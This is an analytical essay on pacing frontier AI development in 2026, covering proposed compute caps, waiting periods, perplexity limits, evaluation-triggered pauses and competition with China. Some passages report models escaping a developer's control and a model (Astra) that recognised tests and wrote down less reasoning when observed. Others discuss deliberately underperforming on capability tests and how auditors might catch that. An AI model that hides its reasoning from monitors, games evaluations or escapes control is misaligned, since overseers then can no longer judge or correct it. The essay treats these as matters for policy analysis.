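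Whether Anthropic issued its warnings for publicity is harder to judge. Tech Trenches shows that they fell close to the company's product launches and financing events. Amodei's September essay, for instance, appeared ten days before the release of Opus 5.5, and the November essay eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic had so many launches and filings in 2026 that this would be hard to avoid. Four of the events that Tech Trenches mentions took place between September and November: a model release on 22 September, the public prospectus on 26 October, two more models on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a 77% chance of appearing that close to one.

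A better reason for suspicion is that while Amodei was publicly calling for strong regulation, Anthropic was privately promoting a weaker draft bill in Congress, which Politico revealed in October. Tech Trenches argues the private draft is the better guide to what the company wants. It may be, though a lobbyist might also draft a weak bill because a strong one has no chance of passing.

The companies' own explanation is that restraint by one developer can spread to others, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The evidence is mixed. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy in 2023 and its promise of evaluators in 2026, although OpenAI's promise was weaker. In April, while Anthropic was withholding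 Mythos, OpenAI was preparing to offer its own hacking tools to selected partners first. But by early December no rival was known to have matched Anthropic's pretraining delay or its 14-day rule. Practices that help a company recruit or avoid blame seem to spread more easily than practices that slow it down.

### What the record shows about acting alone and together

Frontier developers will hold back on their own, as they did repeatedly in 2026 while rivals released new models and investors expected growth. The simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma would rule this out. OpenAI stopped after its models escaped its control, when carrying on might have caused another break-in and more legal trouble. Anthropic held back in November without such an incident, but only for a limited time and on terms it could change. These decisions fit a game in which a short delay does a company little harm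 but a disaster would be very damaging.

No frontier developer has chosen to stop all of its capability research, slowed down for as long as a year, or promised to hold back while a less careful rival overtakes it. In August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some work, Axios summed up their position as "neither is stopping". Anthropic's surviving commitment explicitly ends once it loses its lead. The evidence so far is therefore about small sacrifices, and we can only guess whether developers would make large ones.

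Coordination between developers has not been tested in a comparable way. A test would have required at least two leading developers to stop the same work for the same period, on terms that each could check. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training during the summer of 2026, but each decided separately what to stop and when to restart. The companies made similar promises about evaluators, but they negotiated different terms with different organisations, and neither promise limited what the company could train.

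These rivals can cooperate when their interests align. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese companies that distil their models. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. AI Central calls it the first coordinated defence by the three laboratories. All three wanted to stop the same companies, and none had to give up revenue or research to do so. An agreement to slow down would require them to give up both, but they could use the Forum to negotiate one.

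More than three years of calls for a slowdown have not produced an agreement, which is some evidence that one is hard to reach. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because until the summer of 2026 most of the people calling for a slowdown had no power over a frontier developer. Since then, those with that power have mainly asked governments to act, and have published few terms that a rival could accept or refuse. It is even less certain whether the companies would keep to an agreement, because they have never had one.

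## How much time the proposed measures would buy

An agreement to slow AI would need specific, verifiable terms. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing before long, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. By the end of November 2026, four kinds of proposal were definite enough to examine: a cap on the compute companies use for research, a waiting period before new models can help build their successors, limits on measured capability, and a pause whenever a model fails a safety evaluation.

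### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a developer's compute that goes into making models more capable, for example to 15%. The rest would go to customers and safety research. Enforcing the limit would first require the developer to show how it uses its compute.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the hours of chip time and, depending on the kind of job, details such as who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether its output feeds into training. The company would then convert time on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. Capability research would include training, experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, and running AI models in support of any of these.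 Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. After an independent auditor had verified each category's share of compute, the company would publish the shares. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to misuse monitoring and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), the few things about AI development that outsiders can check now or could check soon include the amount of compute and how it is allocated. An auditor can compare a company's log of computing jobs with the number of chips it owns or rents, then inspect a sample of jobs to see whether they are labelled correctly. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have as much access as a privileged employee, though it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough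 if the penalties were harsh. Software that proves which code a chip has run could add assurance, and a company could defeat it only by tampering with its hardware. Governments are more capable of such tampering, so an international agreement would probably need devices that monitor the traffic inside data centres.

The most obvious way to cheat is to call capability research something else. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that did capability research with that compute would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid testing their company's best methods, since they would have to reveal them.

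A company could also obtain research from compute that doesn't appear in its own log. It might pay another firm to generate training data, or sell cheap access to its models and train on the customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

A company can also get around a percentage cap without lying. If it may use only 15% of its compute for research, it can do more research by buying more chips, even if it has to serve the additional customers at a loss. felipecalerof instead proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a tax that rises as a company approaches it. He would also limit the size of any single training run, because a company that hid some of its research compute would still find it hard to use much of it in one large run.

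### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposed speed limit applies to the models that help with research, not to the compute. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Amodei wants to allow mundane uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters data, but prevent models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

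If a company finished training a model on 1 January, a 90-day rule would keep its researchers on the previous model until the beginning of April. They would lose only the difference between the two models. That loss would be small if the new model were only slightly better at research, and large if it could do a month's work in a week. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the rule to have little effect, and so have less reason to oppose it.

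To check compliance, an auditor would need to know which model did each job and when that model finished training. The compute log that Larsen and Dean describe would contain much of this. The auditor would also have to judge whether a task counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks making this judgment is feasible after some trial and error.

Companies often keep improving a model long after pretraining, so it isn't always clear when training ends. A company could date a model from an early version and then keep updating it. It could also release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Exempting safety research would create another loophole, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if companies abused it. Once the new model was on sale, a contractor might use it to do research that the developer wasn't yet allowed to do.

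Several people want a much longer wait. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months in August, and *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months as a stopgap. A longer wait would have more effect and make small disputes about dates less important.

### Limits on measured capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests setting limits on what models can do, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of *N* tokens

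$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 100% every time would have a log-perplexity of 0. One that always gave it a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as guessing a coin toss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's own scores for its models on internal code that it kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose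 from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range that concerns him.

Under his proposal, developers would jointly promise not to cross a certain limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit and no date. Nobody can therefore estimate how much time the measure would buy. The delay could range from zero, if the monitoring were ready before any model reached the limit, to indefinite, if the milestone proved impossible.

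Perplexity measures pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't register the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. A limit set just under GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models. A developer that reached such a limit could stop improving its pretraining and put its compute into later stages of training without breaking any promise. The limits would therefore need the "other measurements" that OpenAI mentions but doesn't specify.

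Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead removes the difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test. That comparison works because the two companies use the same tokens and OpenAI shared its test data, but OpenAI is unlikely to share the data with everyone.

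A company approaching a limit would want its model to score lower on the test, whereas companies usually want high scores. It could easily train the model to predict the test text badly, then reverse that training later. To prevent this, an outside body would need to hold the test data, run the models itself and examine how the company had trained them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and measuring how much its score rises.

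### Pauses after a failed evaluation

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how one dangerous model could stop work at several companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and stops publishing related research. The other developers are warned and do the same. The first developer then contains the model and works out why it failed, and everyone resumes only once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

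This could happen in four ways:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause together.
- All of them hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires them to test and to pause.

The common auditor seems the most promising of the voluntary versions, because it would learn of a failure directly and could warn every company at once. It might also reduce the antitrust problems that arise when rivals agree among themselves. Alaga and Schuett suggest checking that work had stopped through whistleblower programmes or a third party with powers to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. They also note that developers would need to decide in advance what to do with the idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

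Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a model must be to fail its tests, or how similar another model must be for its developer to have to stop. A company under commercial pressure would argue about both. It could also avoid running the most revealing tests, or run them late.

The tests have become less reliable since 2023. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra could recognize a test about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A scheme that pauses development only after a clear failure would let it continue after an inconclusive result.

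Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the developer, which must argue convincingly that its model won't cause serious harm or escape control, and must stop if auditors aren't convinced. In August the AI Futures Project considered a regime based on such risk assessments the best long-term option. It would slow companies most when the danger was greatest and reward them for choosing safer designs. But the assessments might be crude. The project's own example of a limit was roughly a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month, whereas American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

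Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a sound safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, so he expects development to continue much as before "with a stamp of approval". He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a perfect assessment of a model's deployment would not cover other dangers, such as the theft of the methods behind it. He concedes that safety cases might cause pauses that are too long.

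Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write a rule that Meta or xAI couldn't satisfy with a document that has no substance. He adds that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it actually uses. A compute cap has classification problems, but it at least gives auditors a quantity to measure.

### How long the delays would last

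Nearly all the published estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project, whose members favour a slowdown. The table gives medians for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay. Larsen and Dean call the figure for the cap a rough estimate.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
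| Same waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Same waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do most of the research that improves them. The project's forecasters model this as a loop. A company divides its compute between training models, running experiments and running AI systems that do research. The research produces better algorithms, which together with more training compute produce more capable models, which then do research faster. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters change one part of the loop and compare the date a milestone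 is reached with the date in an otherwise identical run.

A pretraining delay leaves most of this loop running, and the company then resumes pretraining with better algorithms. A waiting period slows the research and applies again to each new model. In the table, the waiting period delays full automation of AI research by roughly its own length, and white-collar automation by up to twice as much, because the company has built more generations of models by then.

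These estimates depend on favourable assumptions. Lifland supposes that the waiting period would apply to every incremental improvement, so companies could not avoid it by making many small releases. The estimates also assume that companies comply. When the project modelled a stricter rule that left only 5% of compute for capability research, it assumed that work labelled as safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, doubling the effective research budget.

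Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much. The project members' median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, and each member considers a wide range of dates possible, so a cap that begins in January 2027 might take effect just before the acceleration or years too early. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. The ranking of the measures seems more trustworthy than the estimated months of delay, because the ranking depends on which parts of the loop keep running.

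The measures would also gain time at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant percentage cap would gain most of its time while models were still relatively weak. A rule on the age of research models would allow faster progress early on and slow it more later. The project values the later time more, since the risks would be greater then and more capable models could help with safety research. Larsen and Dean don't expect an extra year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to establish a more lasting agreement.

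### Checking the estimate for the cap

One can check the estimate for the compute cap without the project's model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that having 16 times as much compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and each halving should cost about the same. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% takes slightly more than two halvings:

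$$13\times\frac{\log(64/15)}{\log 16}\approx 6.8\ \text{months}$$

| Share left for capability research | Halvings from 64% | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.0 | 3.3 months |
| 25% | 1.4 | 4.4 months |
| 15% | 2.1 | 6.8 months |
| 10% | 2.7 | 8.7 months |
| 5% | 3.7 | 12.0 months |

A 15% cap gives a delay of about seven months, which is shorter than Larsen and Dean's figure of a year but roughly comparable. The table also suggests that if a company with a 15% cap passed off another 10% of its compute as safety research, bringing its true share to 25%, the delay would shrink by about a third.

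The cap would delay the company by about seven months, even if it stayed in place for ten years. If the company's total compute keeps growing as before, the cap leaves it with 15/64 of the research compute it would otherwise have had, in both 2027 and 2029. Because it stays the same number of doublings behind, its capabilities follow the same upward path with a fixed lag.

A rule would lower the growth rate only if it slowed the growth of research compute itself. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks models can complete. A government could slow compute growth by lowering the percentage every year or by fixing the total. Westover mentions a limit of 10% of companies' compute spending at the end of 2026. With a fixed total, the delay would grow every year because the uncapped company in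 the comparison would keep adding chips.

The seven-month figure may leave out part of the effect, because less compute also means fewer experiments and so slower improvement in algorithms. In the same paper's equations, the lag grows gradually as the algorithms fall behind, until it equals the time compute would take to grow by a factor of 64/15. If compute doubled every six months, that would be just over a year.

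The delay could be longer still if AI does the research. A company with a weaker model has weaker AI researchers, and under a cap it can also run fewer of them, so its next model arrives later. During a rapid acceleration, progress comes mainly from algorithms, because there isn't time for the supply of chips to grow much. The cap then lengthens every stage, rather than delaying the whole path by a fixed amount. If algorithms improve in proportion to research compute raised to the power λ, each stage takes (64/15)^λ times as long. With λ = 0.5, an acceleration that would have taken a year takes about 13 months longer. That is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the agreement means little, because λ = 0.3 gives a delay of between six and seven months and λ = 0.7 gives about 21.

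METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this feedback already exists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Faster progress can also shorten a delay. The 13-month figure reflects how quickly capabilities grew in the past. If progress became twice as fast, including for a capped company, the company would cross the same capability gap in half the time, and a seven-month delay would shrink to three and a half months. The delay would lengthen only if the cap deprived the company of enough of the speedup to outweigh this effect.

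### Whether progress would catch up afterwards

Critics argue that a slowdown would be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities. While the rules were in force, chips would accumulate and researchers would think of ideas they couldn't try. When the rules ended, developers would use all those chips and ideas at once. AI researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

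AI Impacts argues that a restriction on compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can then return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. Both conditions are plausible for a compute cap. On the day the 15% cap ended, a company could go back to using 64% of its compute for research, more than four times as much as under the cap.

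Ideas would recover more slowly than compute, because researchers need experiments to find out which of their ideas work. In the equations above, algorithms improve unusually fast after the cap ends, but about half of the shortfall remains after a period equal to compute's doubling time divided by λ. If compute doubled every eight months and λ were 0.5, that period would be 16 months. Progress would approach its original path without overtaking it, so a milestone reached soon after the cap ended would still come later than without a cap. The jump would still be dangerous, because people would have less time to respond to each improvement.

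A shortage of compute might also push researchers to find more efficient methods. If compute later became abundant, they could use those methods to get further than they would have without the shortage. Nobody can rule this out, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect labs short of compute to find better software faster than labs with plenty, which can run more experiments.

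Moving compute from research to customers helps a little, because chips that serve customers keep earning money, which gives companies less reason to demand an abrupt end to the cap than if the chips stood idle. Demand for the chips seems plentiful. The cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. But companies could return the chips to research as soon as the rule allowed it.

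It would be better to end the restriction gradually. The adjustable caps that felipecalerof favours could rise over time, releasing the extra compute in small amounts. This would help if the restriction ended as planned, but not if it collapsed. An international agreement could break down overnight, after the parties had spent years accumulating chips that they weren't using for research. The AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder" and has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails. It considers this less important for a domestic slowdown, which would probably last only a year or so.

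Even a short pause could buy many years if AI progress depends on investors' confidence. wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI now advances mainly because investment keeps growing, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, if a pause frightened investors, they would withdraw their money, and only the slow improvement of chips would still drive progress. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

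The same pause can't lead to both a sudden jump and a long slump, because a jump requires companies that still have the money, staff and chips to race. Which is more likely depends partly on the measure. A complete halt might scare investors badly enough to cause a slump. A cap that let companies keep selling to customers would probably preserve most of the industry, so the danger of a jump would remain.

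## Whether China would overtake if American companies slowed down

The estimates of delay so far cover only American companies. The most common objection to slowing these companies down is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. Even Amodei accepts part of this objection. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

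The full argument is that the United States leads by only months and that American law doesn't bind companies in Beijing. If a slowdown lasted longer than that lead, the same dangerous AI would arrive at nearly the same date, but from companies that answer to an authoritarian government. If AI soon does most AI research, a country that took the lead at the right moment might also keep it permanently. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's version of the argument, that "whoever wins AI wins".

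It is roughly true that the American lead is short. But the argument that China would overtake if American companies slowed down also depends on Chinese companies improving just as fast with no American frontier ahead of them, and they probably wouldn't.

### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap on a given day is the time since the leading American model last scored about the same as, or lower than, the best Chinese model released by then on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months in that period and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

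Epoch AI dates models by public release, so it misses those that American companies use privately for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. The measured gap also grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so China looks closest just after a release, when most people write about it.

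The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Companies can train models to do well on public test questions, perhaps without meaning to.

Some figures make the American lead look much smaller than it is. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the performance gap had shrunk to 2.7%. That matches a 39-point difference between the best American and Chinese ratings on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A percentage difference between these ratings means very little because they have no natural zero. If they work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, but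 this preference rate can't be converted into the number of months China would need to catch up.

By late 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the best Chinese model 47 points on one index, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Estimates from politicians and executives vary much more. Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell Nvidia's chips to China, said China was "nanoseconds behind". Most of the evidence fits a lead of six months to a year.

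### How Chinese companies follow American ones

American companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which takes more than half of their compute, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese company can skip some of that work through distillation, which means training its own model on an American model's answers. When DeepSeek distilled its own strongest model into a small one, using 800,000 examples, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

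Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had found that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

IFP estimates that distillation helps Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American companies should get from having more compute. According to ChinaTalk, the 13 months is based on American companies having 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, and the 6.5 months is based on the few relevant experiments, including DeepSeek's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

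The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch AI measured, but the match may be partly luck. If the true lead is nine months, Chinese companies gain only about four months from distillation and everything else that helps them. Some people who build models also think distillation matters less than IFP thinks it does. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that companies mostly use distilled answers to get training started, and that the large gains come from their own reinforcement learning. China also has plenty of experts who could write the training data, though that would cost more. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic detected "very mixed".

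Chinese companies benefit from the American lead in other ways too. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese companies can wait a few months and buy training data for much less than American companies paid. They can also copy methods that others have already shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

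But copying is a poor way to overtake. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation would keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" Claude. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new model outputs to copy and fewer proven ideas to follow.

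### What a slowdown would do to the lead

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the government limits what companies can use, such as compute or automated research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

By a rough calculation from IFP's figures, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16 times to 3.75 times if American companies cut capability research from 64% to 15% of their compute and Chinese companies changed nothing. The table counts each doubling as 3.25 months, as in the earlier estimate for the cap.

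| Situation | American advantage in research compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 15% cap | 3.75 times | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 15% cap, with Chinese compute halved | 7.5 times | 9.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 5% cap | 1.25 times | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

American companies would keep a fairly thin lead under a 15% cap, assuming that distillation halves whatever lead they would otherwise have. If distillation always cut the lead by 6.5 months instead, the cap would eliminate it. Halving seems more realistic, because a follower has less to learn from a model that is only slightly better than its own.

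A percentage cap would shorten the American lead by this much only once. Under a fixed limit on total research compute, the lead without distillation would shrink by another 3.25 months each time Chinese companies doubled their compute. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of about two months, which is much shorter than the present lead.

If American companies halted AI development completely, Chinese companies would overtake them. Chinese companies could keep learning from the last American models and, at their present speed, would match those models in about 6.5 months. If they had to rely on their own research, they would need about 13 months. The idea that a follower slows down with the leader therefore supports a moderate slowdown much better than a long pause by one country.

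In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building models but wait longer to release them. Suppose that China saves six months by following the United States, and American companies then hold every model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the true gap would hardly change and might even widen. The visible gap would shrink, though, because the American models on sale would be older. A government might then abandon the policy in the mistaken belief that China was catching up.

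American companies can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps less with coding, because a customer who uses a model to write software can still see each file it edits and each test it runs. If the defences did work, Chinese companies could copy less, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China less, but the American lead would be long enough to make up for it.

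### Where China gets its chips

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The United States has so much more compute largely because it and its allies restrict what China can buy. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

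Chinese companies depend on American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming cards in 2026 because these fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabelled better chips with an invented brand name. Most often, Chinese companies rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

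Enforcement can close some of these routes. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had postponed releases because it had less access to chips.

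Export controls show that one country can slow another's AI development without its consent. Chinese companies have worked under something like a compute cap since 2022 and have still stayed within months of the frontier, which may be partly because they can follow the companies ahead of them. American companies under a cap would have nobody ahead of them to copy, so the same limit might slow them more.

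Anthropic argues in a policy paper that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping distillation, both of which would benefit Anthropic commercially. A lead that long would allow a much longer slowdown, but the United States might still not slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

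China can also retaliate, because it supplies rare earths for American weapons and many components for American data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, as saying that "Washington has to tread carefully". Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, so a slowdown that had to last a decade could not rely on the controls.

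### Theft, new ideas and a change of policy in Beijing

Theft would close the gap fastest. A Chinese company with a stolen copy of an American model could match it without training its own, but would still need chips to run the model and build on it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* imagines China stealing both models and research secrets but staying three to six months behind through 2028 for lack of compute. Because this is a scenario, it shows only that the reasoning is coherent. Longer release delays would make theft more attractive, because the best models would spend longer in storage. A slowdown could make theft harder if companies used the time to improve security, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its training run.

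A Chinese company might instead discover a much better method. DeepSeek has published its advances in efficiency, so American companies could use them too. Epoch AI notes that the methods behind modern language models and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute for experiments. Under a 15% cap, American companies would run fewer experiments, so the next such discovery would be more likely to come from China than it is now. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to overcome a shortage of chips.

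Qian rejects several other reasons for expecting China to pull ahead. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is of little use without advanced chips. Its large stores of personal data don't help much either, because companies need specialised training material that few Chinese suppliers yet produce.

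The Chinese government could change its policy in either direction. It could put most of the country's AI chips into one national project, which would have far more compute than any Chinese company has today. An American slowdown might persuade the government that such a project could win.

China might also become more cautious. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether President Xi Jinping would then license such models, lock them down or "let it rip". ChinaTalk considers the White House's own response to Mythos a licensing system in all but name. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China would refuse to slow down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

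There is little evidence for his confidence, but China doesn't always act as if winning the AI race matters more than anything else. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected a decisive race within a year or two would probably have let them buy the chips.

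### Lost revenue and free models

A slowdown might also help China if American companies' customers switched to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue, but argues that Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain it.

Zhipu's GLM 5.2 cost less than a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Fable 5, so a customer who moved the same work to Zhipu would pay less than a tenth of what it had paid Anthropic. Many customers wouldn't pay a Chinese developer at all, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so an American customer could run one on an American company's servers. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are short of the chips they would need to serve many more customers.

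If every American developer slowed down, customers would still need a reason to switch from today's models to a Chinese one that was slightly worse. They would be more likely to switch if the slowdown lasted long enough for Chinese models to become better. They might also switch if they stopped trusting that American models would stay available, as some had reason to in June 2026, when government restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

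Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed models by only about four months. A dangerous ability that appears in an American model may therefore soon be available worldwide in a version that nobody can recall, even if the United States stays ahead of China. If Chinese developers depend on American advances, slower American progress would also delay their open models and give everyone longer to prepare. If China did take the lead with open-weight models, American companies could study them and catch up, unless the Chinese government blocked their release.

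### What an international agreement would involve

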